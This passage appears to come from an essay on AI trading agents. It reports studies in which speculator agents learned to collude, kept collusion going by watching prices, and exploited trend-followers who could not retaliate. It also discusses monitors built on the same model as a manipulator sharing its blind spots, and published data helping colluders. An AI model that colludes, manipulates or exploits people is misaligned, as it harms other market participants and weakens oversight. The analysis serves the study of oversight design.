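However, the behavior that foresight discourages depends on who retaliates. Customers punish lies, so an agent that depends on them has a reason to be honest. In both studies by Dou, Goldstein and Ji, the speculators faced retaliation from each other and learned to avoid competing too hard or abandoning a bubble early. Trend-followers did not retaliate, and even an agent that foresees every consequence would still exploit people who cannot respond.

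Finally, the monitors that agents face will be more capable too. AI systems can check claims and watch every trade more cheaply than any human inspector could. If they recognised enough bluffs to pass the three-in-four threshold in the example, bluffing would die out by itself. But monitors that use the same underlying model as a manipulator may share its blind spots, so it would be safer to use several different models.

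Better information can help dishonest traders as well as honest ones. In the quiet market, the speculators could collude because prices let them monitor each other, and the collusion ended when they could no longer see the last price. An overseer who publishes more data to help targets spot manipulation may also help colluders enforce their arrangement. The overseer could collect detailed records and publish them later, but honest traders would also have to wait for them.
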